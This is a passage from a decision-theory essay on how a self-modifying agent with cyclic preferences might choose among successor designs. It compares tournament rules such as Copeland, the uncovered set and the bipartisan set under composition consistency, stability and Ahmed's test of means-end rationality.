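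A's case points to a more general problem. Suppose a successor has a large margin, and a wasteful copy of it is added to the menu. The copy fares the same as the original against every other option, so reversing the one comparison between them makes the copy cover the original. Adding an option that nobody should want has therefore reduced the original's margin to one.

### The Copeland rule and its copies

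Near-identical options are rare in elections, but an agent that chooses among programs can produce any number of them by adding a redundant calculation, writing a longer log or reserving memory that it will never use. Each variant is formally a different program, so it counts as a separate successor. The size of the menu is therefore rather arbitrary, and so is any statement about how much of the menu a rule keeps. The random models are also a poor guide to such menus because the comparisons are far from independent. If B beats A-minus, it will almost certainly beat a second copy of A as well. Seedig found that random tournaments rarely contain groups of options that compare alike with everything outside the group, but more realistic tournaments very often do.

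Copies can also change which successor wins. The Copeland rule, named after A. H. Copeland, accepts the options with the most wins. It is easy to compute and usually selective. On the menu of six it accepts A alone:

| Successor | Wins on the menu of six | Wins without the copies |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 2 |
| A-minus | 3 | |
| B-minus | 2 | |
| D | 0 | 0 |

Without the copies, A, B and C tie. The copies break the tie in A's favour because A beats both of them, while B and C beat only one each. With copies of B and C instead, B would have won alone, and with copies of C and A, C would have. Whoever draws up the menu can therefore pick the winner by choosing which two designs to copy. If the agent's own search generates the menu, the winner could depend on which designs the search explored most thoroughly.

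The Slater set, another rule that usually keeps few options, has a milder form of the problem. It keeps the top option of every ranking that agrees with as many of the agent's pairwise preferences as possible. Without the copies, it keeps A, B and C, because a ranking with any one of them on top needs to override only one preference. On the menu of six, the best rankings override two preferences, and only A or C can be on top of such a ranking. One is A, A-minus, B, B-minus, C, D, and another is C, A, A-minus, B, B-minus, D. Any ranking with B on top overrides at least three. Adding the copies therefore eliminates B, even though each copy is no better than its original.

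The number of wins is a meaningful measure of how well a successor does only if the field is a fair sample of alternatives, and a menu full of variants isn't one. Even without copies, the Copeland rule can disagree with the more careful rules. In the smallest example in Seedig, which has eight options, the option with the most wins lies outside the minimal covering set, the bipartisan set and the tournament equilibrium set.

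### Composition consistency

Composition consistency, which lets an agent treat a group of like options as a single one, prevents copies from having this effect. To state it precisely, suppose the agent can divide its menu into groups $T_1, \dots, T_k$ so that, for any two groups, every member of one beats every member of the other. Let $\tilde{T}$ be the smaller tournament in which each group counts as a single option. A rule $S$ is composition-consistent if, for every such division of a menu $T$,

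$$S(T) = \bigcup_{i \in S(\tilde{T})} S(T_i).$$

The total number of successors the agent keeps is therefore the sum of the numbers it keeps from each accepted group. If an accepted group has a best member, the agent keeps exactly one successor from it. For example, a group made up of a successor and its wasteful copies adds one to the total, however many copies there are.

Brandt and colleagues also describe a weaker condition. It requires only that changing the preferences inside a group doesn't affect which outside options the rule accepts, or whether it accepts anything from the group. The top cycle and the Slater set meet this condition but not the full one. Adding copies to a group never changes whether the top cycle accepts anything from that group, but the top cycle can accept every copy. Adding members to a group can also change whether the Slater set accepts anything from it, which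 the weaker condition allows.

The Copeland rule fails even the weak condition, because the preferences within a group affect how many wins its best member has. In a group of three, the best member gets two wins from inside the group if the three can be ranked without a cycle, but each member gets only one if they form a cycle.

| Rule | Menu of six | Without the copies | Composition consistency |
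|---|---|---|---|
| Top cycle | A, B, C, A-minus, B-minus | A, B, C | weak |
| Uncovered set | A, B, C | A, B, C | full |
| Banks set | A, B, C | A, B, C | full |
| Minimal covering set | A, B, C | A, B, C | full |
| Bipartisan set | A, B, C | A, B, C | full |
| Tournament equilibrium set | A, B, C | A, B, C | full |
| Slater set | A, C | A, B, C | weak |
| Copeland rule | A | A, B, C | neither |

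An agent that prefers to count wins could merge the groups first, choose among them and then choose within the winning groups. On the menu of six, this would restore the tie between A, B and C. Brandt and colleagues note that the time needed to find the groups grows only in proportion to the number of pairwise comparisons, and that dividing the menu can also speed up the composition-consistent rules that are otherwise slow to compute.

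Merging works only if all members of a group compare in the same way with everything outside it. The copies of A on the menu with 303 successors don't, so composition consistency guarantees nothing here. For example, a copy of A that wastes five units beats the copy of B that wastes four, but a copy of A that wastes six loses to it. The uncovered set still keeps only the three successors without waste, because they cover all the others. If a slightly altered version of A beat some successor that A loses to, A would not cover that version, and both could survive.

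Even exact groups can inflate the count if their members form a cycle. Suppose A comes in three versions with tiny differences in speed, reliability and cost, so that the first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first. All three beat B and lose to C. The uncovered set keeps all five successors, as its definition requires, because no version of A beats both of the others. But an agent that is equally likely to pick each of the five will choose a version of A 60% of the time, only because A has more versions.

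The bipartisan lottery avoids this by giving B and C a probability of 1/3 each and dividing the remaining third equally among the versions of A. More generally, each group gets the total probability it would have had as a single option, however many versions it contains. An agent that must choose at random among the accepted successors can therefore use the lottery to keep trivial variants from shifting the odds between A, B and C.

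## Does the rule stay consistent when the menu changes?

A self-modifying agent that searches for successors rarely has a fixed menu. It finds new designs, loses old ones that fail a test or need too many resources to build, and may delete rejected designs to save memory. No rule that follows cyclic preferences can be consistent in every way under such changes. But the top cycle, the minimal covering set and the bipartisan set have a kind of consistency that the uncovered set and the Banks set lack.

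### Losing successors

*Local Rationalizability and Choice Consistency* (Dong, 2021) illustrates contraction consistency, or alpha, with the example of Carl, who would be content with either a BMW or a Dacia. If someone else buys the Dacia, Carl should still accept the BMW.

An agent with cyclic preferences must violate alpha. When a menu has no maximal option, the agent prefers some other option on the menu to whichever one it chooses, and it would reject its choice if those two were the only options.

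Amartya Sen proved in 1971 that a rule satisfies both alpha and gamma (expansion consistency) if and only if there is one fixed preference relation such that, on every menu, the rule accepts exactly the options that nothing else on the menu beats (cited in Brandt and Harrenstein, 2009, *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability*). If an agent's rule violates alpha, no single preference relation can explain all its choices in this way.

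On the menu of six, an agent that uses the uncovered set accepts A, B and C. If B turns out to be impossible to build, A, B-minus and C form a cycle, so B-minus becomes acceptable. If B-minus is also unavailable, C beats everything that remains, and the agent has to reject A although nothing about A has changed. The agent should therefore keep B-minus on the menu until B is built.

### Gaining successors

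A rule satisfies Gamma if, whenever it accepts an option from both of two menus, it also accepts that option from the combined menu. A rule can do this even when preferences are cyclic. Suppose there are no ties and x belongs to the top cycles of menus $M$ and $N$. Then x reaches every other option in $M$ through a chain of wins inside $M$, and every other option in $N$ through a chain inside $N$. These chains still exist on the combined menu, so x reaches everything there and belongs to its top cycle. The same proof works for the uncovered set if we allow only chains of one or two wins.

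The stricter rules violate gamma. Among the five successors P to T, R belongs to two cycles. In one, R beats T, T beats Q and Q beats R. In the other, R beats S, S beats P and P beats R. The minimal covering set, the bipartisan set and the tournament equilibrium set all accept R from each cycle but reject it from the full menu of five. The Banks set accepts X from the cycle of X, W1 and L1 and from the two similar cycles, but rejects it from the menu that combines all three. Moulin's theorem implies that such failures are unavoidable, because the uncovered set is the smallest rule that meets his conditions, which include gamma.

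The Schwartz set also fails if there are ties. In the earlier example, A, B and C form the usual cycle, while E beats B and ties with A and C. The Schwartz set includes A when the menu is the cycle or the pair of A and E. When the menu is all four successors, it includes only E.

Brandt and Dong explain gamma in terms of "local rationalizability". The agent may use a different preference relation on each menu, provided that no relation contains a cycle and that a strict preference on a larger menu also holds on every smaller menu with both options. Adding successors can therefore cancel a strict preference, but never create or reverse one. On each menu, the agent accepts every option that no other option beats under that menu's relation.

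Every rule of this kind satisfies gamma. If some y beat x on the combined menu, y would be in one of the two original menus and have beaten x there. Brandt and Dong credit a 2008 paper by Tyson with the converse, that every rule satisfying gamma is of this kind.

The top cycle cancels every preference that lies on a cycle, including the preference against waste, which ranks A over A-minus. If there are no ties, the uncovered set cancels only preferences that lie on a cycle of three. It keeps the preference for A over A-minus, because A beats everything that A-minus beats. The preference for C over A lies on a cycle of three, so both rules cancel it when B is on the menu. The preference returns when B is removed, which is why both rules fail alpha.

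Brandt and Dong also describe a rule called split cycle, which cancels only the weakest preferences in each cycle. It requires a measure of how strong each preference is, but an agent with three criteria can count how many of them support that preference. On the menu of six, the preferences among A, B and C all have a majority of two to one, so the rule cancels all three. It keeps the preference against waste, which is unanimous. Split cycle therefore accepts A, B and C.

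Gamma alone doesn't guarantee such an even-handed result. "Two-stage majoritarian choice" (Horan and Sprumont, 2022) proposes a rule that satisfies gamma but accepts exactly one option from every menu without ties. The rule requires a fixed ranking of all the options, which the agent would have to get from somewhere other than its preferences. If a higher-ranked option beats x, the rule cancels x's wins over all the options ranked above x. With the ranking A, B, C, it cancels C's win over A because B ranks above C and beats it, so the rule accepts only A. But if the agent then deleted B, which it had rejected, it would have to switch from A to C.

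If an agent's rule violates gamma, the agent can repair it by accepting more options, and Brandt and Dong prove that there is a unique smallest way to do this. The repaired rule accepts x if, for every rival y, the original rule accepts x from some part of the menu that contains both. The Copeland rule accepts only A from the menu of six. The repaired version also accepts B and C, because the original accepts them from three-way cycles. It still rejects A-minus, since A has more wins on any menu that contains both.

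### Treating the accepted set as the unit

Alpha and gamma follow a single option from menu to menu. Brandt and Harrenstein point out that a choice rule selects a set, and they propose to test what happens to the set as a whole. Let $S(M)$ be the choice set from menu $M$. Their two conditions are

$$\hat{\alpha}:\ \text{if } S(M)\subseteq N\subseteq M, \text{ then } S(N)=S(M),$$

$$\hat{\gamma}:\ \text{if } S(M)=S(N), \text{ then } S(M\cup N)=S(M).$$

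The first condition requires that removing rejected options never changes the choice set. The second requires that if two menus lead to the same choice set, the menu that combines them does too. A rule is stable, as defined earlier, if and only if it satisfies both.

The first condition alone settles what the agent should do with a simple cycle. If it accepted only A from A, B and C, deleting B would force it to take C. If it accepted A and B, deleting C would force it to reject B. The other cases are similar, so it must accept all three. Unlike earlier arguments for this result, this one doesn't rely on ignoring the options' names, which an agent with a favourite might refuse to do.

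Brandt and Harrenstein prove that a rule satisfies $\hat{\alpha}$ if and only if the agent chooses as though it had a preference relation over sets of options and took the best set from each menu. That relation can still contain a cycle. On the simple cycle, {A, B, C} is preferred to each of its proper subsets, but {A} is still preferred to {B}, {B} to {C}, and {C} to {A}. A best set still exists only because {A, B, C} is available whenever all three options are.

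Treating the set as the unit also raises a worry, because the agent will build only one successor. Suppose it accepts A, B and C and picks A. Stability guarantees only that removing *rejected* successors leaves the accepted set unchanged, so A might become unacceptable if B drops out. This guarantee is weaker than alpha, but it covers the deletions that the agent is most likely to make on purpose.

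### Which rules are stable?

The top cycle is stable when there are no ties. No outsider beats a member, so chains between members never leave the set. Deleting outsiders breaks none of these chains, and the members still beat every outsider that remains, so the top cycle doesn't change. If two menus have the same top cycle, its members beat every outsider on both, so it is also the top cycle of the combined menu.

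The bipartisan set is defined by a lottery that has to satisfy one inequality for every option on the menu. Deleting an option with zero probability removes an inequality and leaves the others unchanged, so the same lottery still works, and no other does. If two menus have the same bipartisan set, deleting every option outside it leaves the same smaller menu, so both menus have the same lottery. That lottery satisfies the inequalities for both menus, and so for the combined menu.

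The minimal covering set passes because each outsider is tested against the set alone. Suppose $X$ is the minimal covering set of a menu and the agent deletes some outsiders. $X$ is still a covering set, so only a smaller covering set $Y$ inside $X$ could replace it. Let $z$ be any deleted option. Some $x$ in $X$ covers $z$ when $z$ joins $X$. If $x$ is in $Y$, it also covers $z$ when $z$ joins $Y$. If not, some $y$ in $Y$ covers $x$ when $x$ joins $Y$, so $y$ beats everything in $Y$ that $x$ beats, including everything in $Y$ that $z$ beats. And $z$ can't beat $y$, because then $x$ would also beat $y$, but $y$ beats $x$. So $y$ covers $z$. $Y$ would therefore be a covering set of the original menu, which contradicts $X$ being the smallest. The second condition holds because outsiders are tested one at a time, so an outsider that fails the test on either menu also fails it on the combined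 one.

The uncovered set fails both conditions on the menu of P to T. Deleting T, the only successor it excludes, makes it exclude R too. It also consists of P, Q and S when either R or T alone is deleted, but includes R when both are present. The Banks set is the same on all these menus, so it fails both conditions too.

This is a problem for an agent that re-runs its rule. Two agents with identical preferences could disagree about whether R is acceptable only because one of them had deleted successors it had rejected. Deleting rejected successors can shrink the uncovered set but never enlarge it, because each rejected successor that remains is still covered by an accepted one. Iterating the rule until the set stops shrinking doesn't make the rule stable, since Brandt and Harrenstein report that the iterated uncovered set violates $\hat{\gamma}$.

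The Copeland rule and the Slater set fail more seriously. From the menu of six, the Copeland rule accepts only A, and the Slater set accepts A and C. After the agent deletes the wasteful copies and D, all of which they had rejected, both accept A, B and C. Rules that add up points for ranks are no better. Suppose there are three successors and six equally important criteria. Three criteria rank the successors a > c > b, two rank them b > a > c, and one ranks them c > b > a. With two points for first place and one for second, a scores 8 and b and c score 5 each, so the agent accepts only a. Once it deletes c, three criteria favour a and three favour b, so both are acceptable. Brandt and Harrenstein prove that every rule that adds up points for ranks fails in this way.

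Ties create a conflict between stability and a principle that looks hard to give up, which is to accept exactly the unbeaten options whenever there are any. Suppose again that A beats B, B beats C, and A ties with C. Only A is unbeaten, so an ordinary maximizer accepts only A. Removing B from the menu leaves C unbeaten too, so the maximizer must then accept both A and C. Brandt and Harrenstein use a similar example to show that no rule that follows this principle can be stable. The Schwartz set follows it in this example and accepts only A. Any stable rule has to accept C here, as the top cycle does, even though B beats C.

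### Searching with a stable rule

Stability saves an agent work as its menu grows. Suppose the agent's rule has chosen a shortlist $X$ from everything found so far, and the agent then discovers a new design. If the rule rejects the new design from a menu of just $X$ and that design, $\hat{\gamma}$ guarantees that $X$ is still the correct choice set for the full menu. The agent doesn't have to compare the new design with anything it rejected earlier. With the uncovered set, this shortcut can give the wrong answer. An agent that had found P, Q, S and T would have a shortlist of P, Q and S. If it then found R, it would reject R after comparing it with the shortlist, although the rule accepts R from all five.

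The shortcut stops working when the newcomer is accepted. Suppose an agent finds A and B first and accepts A. If it deletes B and then finds C, it accepts only C, but if it had kept B, it would have accepted all three. Deleting rejected designs is always safe only if the agent's rule is "path independent", which means that dividing any menu into parts, choosing from each part and then choosing among the survivors always gives the same result as choosing from the whole menu. Brandt and Harrenstein show that path independence is equivalent to alpha and $\hat{\alpha}$ together, so a cycle rules it out. The agent should therefore keep the designs it rejects and reconsider them whenever a newcomer makes the shortlist.

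Brandt, Seedig and colleagues (2020), in *On the Structure of Stable Tournament Solutions*, prove that any stable rule is determined by a much cruder one. The cruder rule rejects an option only when the stable rule would reject that option and no other. Otherwise it accepts the whole menu. To recover the stable rule's choice set from a menu, the agent looks for the smallest set from which the crude rule rejects nothing, and where the crude rule would reject any other single option from the menu if it were added.

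For the top cycle, the crude rule rejects an option only if it loses to every other option. For the bipartisan set on the menu of six, the agent has to know that the rule accepts all of A, B and C, and that it rejects A-minus, B-minus or D when one of them alone is added to those three. An agent that wants to design its own stable rule therefore only has to decide when to drop a single successor and keep all the others. However, many crude rules don't lead to a stable one.

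Seedig showed that a stable rule keeps at least half the options on average, so no stable rule is more selective than the bipartisan set by that measure. Brandt and colleagues add that, among rules this selective, the bipartisan set is the only one that is stable, monotonic and composition-consistent, and that accepts every option when all have the same number of wins. They admit that the last requirement is less appealing than the others. It seems harmless for an agent that has no further information about its successors, but an agent that knows its criteria might have grounds for choosing among them even when their wins are equal.

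### Does consistency matter apart from the agent's aims?

All these conditions compare choices from one menu with choices from another. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, calls the idea behind such comparisons "essentially confused". He argues that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

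Brandt and Harrenstein discuss an example of the kind Sen uses, in which a modest person won't take the largest piece of cake. Offered a medium piece and a small one, this person takes the small one. If there is also a large piece, they take the medium one. These choices violate both alpha and $\hat{\alpha}$, because removing the rejected large piece changes the choice. But they are reasonable for someone who wants to avoid taking the largest piece.

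Brandt and Harrenstein reply that a violation may only mean that the model has left something out. Describing each option as a piece of cake together with the pieces left for others would remove the inconsistency. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, respond to Sen by building external norms into the standard theory, with a concept they call norm-conditional rationalizability. All four seem to concede the main point, since someone still has to look at the chooser's aims to decide which description or norm is right. The objection to redescribing Maurice's holidays at will applies here too.

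Sen's objection weakens the case for requiring the agent with six successors to satisfy alpha. Alpha is not binding in itself, and the agent's preferences explain the violation, since adding B to the menu introduces an objection to C.

The objection applies equally to stability, so the agent's reasons to care about stability must come from its aims. It judges successors only by their outcomes, so it has no counterpart to the modest person's reason. It wants to save memory and comparisons, and a stable rule lets it do so more safely. It also has an interest in not being steered. If its rule satisfies $\hat{\alpha}$, nobody can change its choice set by adding a design that it will reject, whereas wasteful copies can decide the winner under the Copeland rule.

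A rejected design can still provide evidence about the others. If T turned out to contain a hidden back door, the agent might come to distrust every design from the same source, including R. But the agent's pairwise preferences would then have changed, and none of these conditions requires a choice to stay the same when the preferences behind it change.

### What one rule can't combine

If preferences can be cyclic, no rule can satisfy gamma, be stable and reject every covered option. A stable rule must accept all three members of any simple cycle, and if it also satisfies gamma, it must then accept every uncovered option, by the same argument as for C under Lombardi's conditions. If it rejects every covered option too, it is the uncovered set, which isn't stable.

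Gamma looks like the least harmful of the three requirements to give up. The minimal covering set violates it by rejecting R from the menu of P to T, but R's only advantage over Q on that menu is that R beats T, and the agent rejects T anyway. Giving up stability makes the result depend on which rejected successors the agent happens to have deleted, and giving up the third requirement can mean accepting waste.

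The table covers menus without ties, where the Schwartz set is the same as the top cycle. No rule in it satisfies alpha.

| Rule | Satisfies gamma | Stable | Rejects every covered option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top cycle | yes | yes | no |
| Uncovered set | yes | no | yes |
| Banks set | no | no | yes |
| Minimal covering set | no | yes | yes |
| Bipartisan set | no | yes | yes |
| Tournament equilibrium set | no | up to 14 options, but not always | yes |
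| Slater set | no | no | yes |
| Copeland rule | no | no | yes |

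## Can the agent choose in steps without defeating its own ends?

An agent often narrows its menu before it picks a successor. It might buy hardware that runs only some of its designs, or drop one line of work to pay for another. When it then applies its rule to the remaining designs, it may accept one that it would have rejected from the full menu. The agent would then have defeated its own ends without outside interference. Choosing from the top cycle always prevents this, but only because it allows wasteful copies, and no rule that always rejects such copies can prevent it.

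### Ahmed's test

The philosopher Arif Ahmed bases a definition of rationality on this kind of self-defeat in *Rational choice*, an essay posted in 2020 as *What rationality is*. Ahmed describes a sequence of choices as a decision tree, in which each option is either a final outcome or a further choice. For a tree $T$, let $T^*$ be the set of all outcomes the agent could reach, and let $C^*(T)$ be the outcomes it might end up with if it follows its rule $C$ at every step. The agent is means-end rational if and only if

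$$C^*(T) \subseteq C(T^*) \quad \text{for every tree } T.$$

However the steps are arranged, the agent ends up with something it would have accepted if it had faced all the outcomes at once.

Ahmed illustrates failure with a party guest who prefers the larger of any two amounts of wine, but would choose exactly one glass from the full range. The host offers a first glass and, if the guest takes it, a second. The guest either refuses the first glass and gets nothing, or accepts it and ends up drinking two. Only the guest's own choices prevented the guest from having just one glass.

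Ahmed wants a theory of rationality that gives irrational people a reason to change that they themselves can appreciate. Failing the test provides such a reason, because we can show the agent a tree in which its own choices may lead to an outcome that it rejects and was free to avoid. If the agent has foresight, it will even prefer to have its later choices restricted. The guest would be glad if the host agreed in advance to stop at one glass, although this makes no new outcome available.

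If an agent passes the test, no decision tree leads it to an option it finds unacceptable. Critics can object that its preferences are cyclic or violate alpha, but it can reply that it always gets something it finds acceptable. Ahmed concludes that passing the test is the strongest condition that nobody can violate without going wrong by their own standards.

This relies on a narrow view of what rationality is for, which Ahmed acknowledges but doesn't defend. Derek Parfit thought it irrational to prefer agony on a Tuesday to mild pain on any other day, because the day of the week is no reason to prefer the worse pain. Ahmed answers that if someone's preferences of this kind were consistent, nobody could argue that person out of them. Someone who sides with Parfit will think an agent can pass the test and still be irrational, but even they should worry about an agent that fails it.

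### A money pump that works on agents with foresight

An agent that looks ahead can escape the standard money pump by stopping early. In 1997 Rabinowicz discovered a version that it can't escape in this way, because the exploiter repeats every offer that the agent refuses. In Ahmed's telling, Alice starts with A. On each of three mornings she may pay one cent to trade A for C, C for B, or B for A, depending on what she has. Her final holding depends only on how many trades she makes:

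| Trades | Final holding |
|---|---|
| 0 | A |
| 1 | C − 1¢ |
| 2 | B − 2¢ |
| 3 | A − 3¢ |

Paying a cent or two doesn't change Alice's cyclic preferences, so she prefers each row of the table to the one above it. She also prefers keeping A to ending up with A − 3¢. Suppose she uses backward induction, predicting her last choice first and working back. On the third morning she will trade no matter what she holds. She knows this on the second morning, so trading then adds one trade to the total, and she prefers the outcome with one more trade. The same reasoning applies on the first morning, when her choice seems to be between three trades and two. She therefore trades every time and ends up with A − 3¢, although she could have kept A for free.

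The pump works even if Alice can happily choose from the whole cycle, because she faces only two options at a time. Still, Rabinowicz doubts that it proves her preferences irrational, since a well-grounded attitude can also leave a person open to exploitation. For example, someone who expects to be brainwashed into being too sceptical has good reason not to defer to their future beliefs, but a bookmaker who comes back after the brainwashing can exploit this.

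Ahmed has a more direct reply. Suppose that from all four holdings Alice would accept any except A − 3¢, but that she would accept any of the other three if A were no longer available. If she trades on the first morning, she gives up A and might end up with A − 3¢. If she refuses, she can no longer end up with A − 3¢, and every remaining outcome is acceptable, so she refuses. The holdings she would accept from each menu are exactly its uncovered set, because A covers A − 3¢ on the full menu, and the other three form a cycle once A is gone.

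In backward induction, Alice compares the two outcomes she expects. Ahmed thinks she should instead ask which of them is acceptable given everything she can still reach. The two methods agree for anyone who satisfies both alpha and beta, which may be why people rarely distinguish them. For anyone else, Ahmed says, the pump only discredits combining cyclic preferences with backward induction.

The case of the self-torturer, which Ahmed takes from Quinn, makes this more persuasive. Every week for 100 weeks, a man may accept $10,000 for a permanent increase in pain too small to notice. He prefers each level to the one before, but he would never choose the highest if he could pick from the whole range. If he reasons by backward induction, he accepts every offer and ends up a millionaire in constant agony. Ahmed shows that the man's preferences among the outcomes can pass the test, as long as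 he declines at some point. It seems better to give up backward induction than to insist that he change his preferences.

### Paying at the first opportunity

Rabinowicz's pump has a weakness. To predict what would happen if she refused the first trade, Alice has to assume that she would act rationally afterwards. But the refusal would itself be irrational by backward induction, and if she had made one mistake, she might expect to make another.

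Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) avoid this with their Upfront Money Pump, presented in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*. The agent starts with the plan for A. The exploiter first offers A-minus in exchange. If the agent refuses, the exploiter offers B, and after a second refusal, C. Accepting any offer ends the sequence.

At the last offer, the agent would choose C over A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and the agent would choose B. The first offer is then a choice between A-minus and B, and the agent chooses A-minus. It gives up resources at the first offer for a design it already had.

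The argument assumes only that, after rational moves, the agent stays rational and expects to do so. Suppose it would be rational to refuse the first offer. If it were also rational to refuse the second, the agent would expect to end up with C, even though it prefers B and could have had it. So it must take B at the second offer. But then refusing the first offer leads to B, and the agent prefers A-minus to B, so refusing wasn't rational. If the agent's preferences remain cyclic when the options differ in cost by one cent, a longer sequence of the same kind can make it pay a million dollars at the first step.

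An agent that follows Ahmed would refuse A-minus, because it rejects A-minus from the menu of A, A-minus, B and C. It would then get B or C, both of which it accepts. *Money-Pump Arguments* objects that the agent can still follow the reasoning just given. If it knows that refusing leads to B, it is really choosing between A-minus and B, and it prefers A-minus.

This objection has some force. The agent rejects A-minus only because A is available, and it won't take A either, because it prefers C at the last offer. But the agent that follows Ahmed wastes nothing, and it's hard to see why it should want to use backward induction, which would make it pay for something it could have had for free.

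### Dividing the menu

Ahmed's reply works for Alice because one of her first moves is safe. The harder question is whether a safe move always exists.

Ahmed answers this question with a version of the test for menus. Suppose someone divides a menu into parts, which may overlap but together contain every option, and the agent picks a part and then chooses from it. There must be at least one part from which the agent would accept only options that it would also accept from the whole menu. A rule that meets this condition for every menu and every division also works in longer trees, because at each step the agent can find a move that leads only to outcomes it would accept from all those it can still reach.

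An equivalent condition, which is easier to check, is that every menu contains an anchor, meaning an option such that every smaller menu containing it yields only options acceptable from the whole menu. If a menu has an anchor, then however the menu is divided, some part contains the anchor, and that part is safe. If it has no anchor, every option belongs to some unsafe part, and these unsafe parts together form a division on which the rule fails.

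In the simple cycle of A, B and C, an agent that accepts only A fails the test when someone divides the menu into {A, C} and {B, C}, because these yield C and B. If it accepts A and B, it passes with B as the anchor, since {A, B} yields A and {B, C} yields B. So the agent can leave out one member of a cycle and still pass, but not two. This already excludes the rule that Horan and Sprumont proposed, which always accepts exactly one option when there are no ties.

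Ahmed also proves that every rule that passes the test satisfies gamma. If the agent accepts x from every part, it accepts x from the safe part, so x must be acceptable from the whole. This is a serious reason to keep gamma, which had seemed the least harmful condition to give up. Suppose the five successors P to T are divided into the two cycles that contain R, {Q, R, T} and {P, R, S}. R is in the minimal covering set of each part but not of the whole menu, so whichever part the agent picks, it could end up with a successor it had rejected. The Banks set, the bipartisan set, the tournament equilibrium set, the Slater set and the Copeland rule all violate gamma, so they fail the test too.

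The top cycle, the Schwartz set and the uncovered set remain. The verdicts on them here come from checking each one directly against Ahmed's definition, not from published results.

The top cycle passes this test, and any of its members can serve as the anchor. Let x be in the top cycle of the full menu, and take any smaller menu that contains x. Every option in the smaller menu's top cycle reaches x through a chain, and x reaches everything on the full menu. Those options therefore reach everything on the full menu too, so they belong to its top cycle. The argument also works with ties.

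The Schwartz set can fail when there are ties. Suppose again that A beats B, B beats C, and A ties with C. The rule accepts only A from the whole menu. But if someone divides the menu into {A, C} and {B, C}, the first part may leave C and the second leaves B. B beats C, so the agent ends up with B. An agent that accepts exactly the unbeaten options fails in the same way. The Schwartz set still passes with the test scores of 92, 90 and 88, where only the gap between 92 and 88 counts, because 92 is an anchor.

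Ties can also lead to waste when the agent's strict preferences have no cycle. Suppose A-minus and B-minus are slightly wasteful copies of A and B. The agent prefers A to A-minus and B to B-minus, but every other pair ties. The Schwartz set of all four options contains only A and B, but the Schwartz sets of {A, B-minus} and {A-minus, B} each contain both options. If the agent first picks one of these pairs and then chooses from it, it may end up with a wasteful copy whose original was available at the start.

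### Two platforms and three copies

The uncovered set satisfies gamma, but it still fails. Suppose the agent must buy one of two hardware platforms before it builds its successor. The first runs B and C well, but can run A only with some waste. The second runs A and C well, but can run B only with some waste. The full menu is A, A-minus, B, B-minus and C, from which the uncovered set rejects both wasteful copies. The platforms divide it into

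$$\{A\text{-minus},\, B,\, C\} \quad \text{and} \quad \{A,\, B\text{-minus},\, C\}.$$

Each part is a three-way cycle, so its uncovered set contains all three options. If the agent buys a platform and then picks at random, it has a one-in-three chance of getting a wasteful copy, whichever platform it bought.

Any rule that depends only on the pattern of preferences must treat the members of such a cycle alike, so it fails the test if it rejects both copies from the full menu. Nishimura and Ok's rule, which first removes options that are surely worse than another, also fails. The agent is sure that A is better than A-minus, but it isn't sure of any preference within either part, so the rule removes nothing after the agent has bought a platform. The split cycle rule fails similarly, because every preference in each part has the same majority of two criteria to one.

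The agent might reply that it has done nothing wrong, since it never took an option that was unacceptable at the time. It rejected A-minus because it could have had A, which isn't available on the first platform. But A became unavailable only because the agent bought that platform, and the other platform rules out B in the same way. Like the guest who wants the host to stop at one glass, the agent would rather sign a contract for B before choosing a platform, if it could, than choose freely.

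The agent could avoid the problem on this menu by treating one of the copies differently. If it rejects B-minus from {A, B-minus, C} and accepts the other two, the second platform is safe. The test allows the agent to leave out one member of a cycle in this way. The agent can extend this rule to the rest of the menu with A as the anchor. The rule then depends on labels as well as preferences, because B-minus has to count as wasteful even when B isn't available, but this doesn't look like a serious drawback.

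Unfortunately, labels stop helping once the menu contains a wasteful copy of C as well. Suppose that C-minus still beats A, just as A-minus beats B and B-minus beats C. Now divide the six designs into pairs:

$$\{A\text{-minus},\, B\}, \quad \{B\text{-minus},\, C\}, \quad \{C\text{-minus},\, A\}.$$

The agent's pairwise preferences select the wasteful copy in all three choices. To pass the test, any rule that agrees with these preferences must therefore accept at least one of the three copies from the full menu. If the rule also ignores labels, it must accept all three, because they have matching positions in the pattern of preferences.

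John Cantwell designed this tree as a money pump in 2002. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz think it unsuitable for that purpose, because an agent that starts with A might end up with C-minus, which it prefers to A, and it isn't clear that anyone profits. Their objection matters for whether someone can exploit the agent, but not for Ahmed's test, which is only whether the agent gets something it would have rejected.

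Gustafsson repairs the pump by adding chance. The agent starts with a lottery that gives it A, B or C with equal probability. It can immediately swap it for a lottery over A-minus, B-minus and C-minus. If it refuses, the exploiter waits for the draw and then offers C for A, A for B, or B for C, in each case with twice as much waste. The agent would accept any of these trades, so refusing the first swap gives it an equal chance of each design with double waste. It therefore accepts the first swap and the waste that comes with it, although it could have kept the original lottery. Ahmed's advice doesn't help, because neither accepting nor refusing the first swap leads to a lottery that the agent would accept if offered the full range.

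### Accept the waste or remember the past?

An agent can pass the test by accepting wasteful copies from the beginning, as the top cycle does. On the menu with 303 successors, the top cycle accepts a hundred units of pointless waste. The agent can then never end up with something it had rejected, because it rejects so little. This is a poor reason to adopt the top cycle, since a rule that accepted everything from every menu, even D when A was available, would also pass. Passing Ahmed's test means that nobody can use the agent's own standards against it, but those standards may still be bad.

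The agent could instead remember the options it used to have. On the first platform, it would then decline A-minus because A had been available. Ahmed's framework excludes this because its rules depend only on the options that remain. Gustafsson defends the same restriction under the name Decision-Tree Separability. On this principle, what is rational at one point in a tree depends only on the parts that the agent can still reach from there.

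In the platforms example, the agent gives up very little by relying on memory. It accepts all three remaining designs anyway, so it can choose among them based on what it remembers and take B or C. Gustafsson discusses a similar policy, the Conservative Approach, which is to follow one's earlier plan unless one now prefers not to. Gustafsson objects that departing from the plan without such a preference doesn't seem irrational. That's a reason not to require the policy of every rational agent, but an agent can still adopt it as a habit.

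With the three pairs, relying on memory requires much more of the agent. If it has narrowed its menu to A-minus and B, it must take B although it prefers A-minus. Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to choose against a preference that already accounts for everything the agent cares about. The chance to have A is gone, and regretting it is like worrying about any other sunk cost.

The usual counterexample is Mark Machina's example of a mother who has one treat and two children and tosses a coin to decide who gets it. She is indifferent between them before the toss, but afterward she prefers to give it to the winner. The past seems to matter to her preference, but Gustafsson answers that she cares about fairness, which is part of the outcome. The agent with the six designs judges each successor by what that successor will bring about, so the agent has no similar reason to care that A was once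 available.

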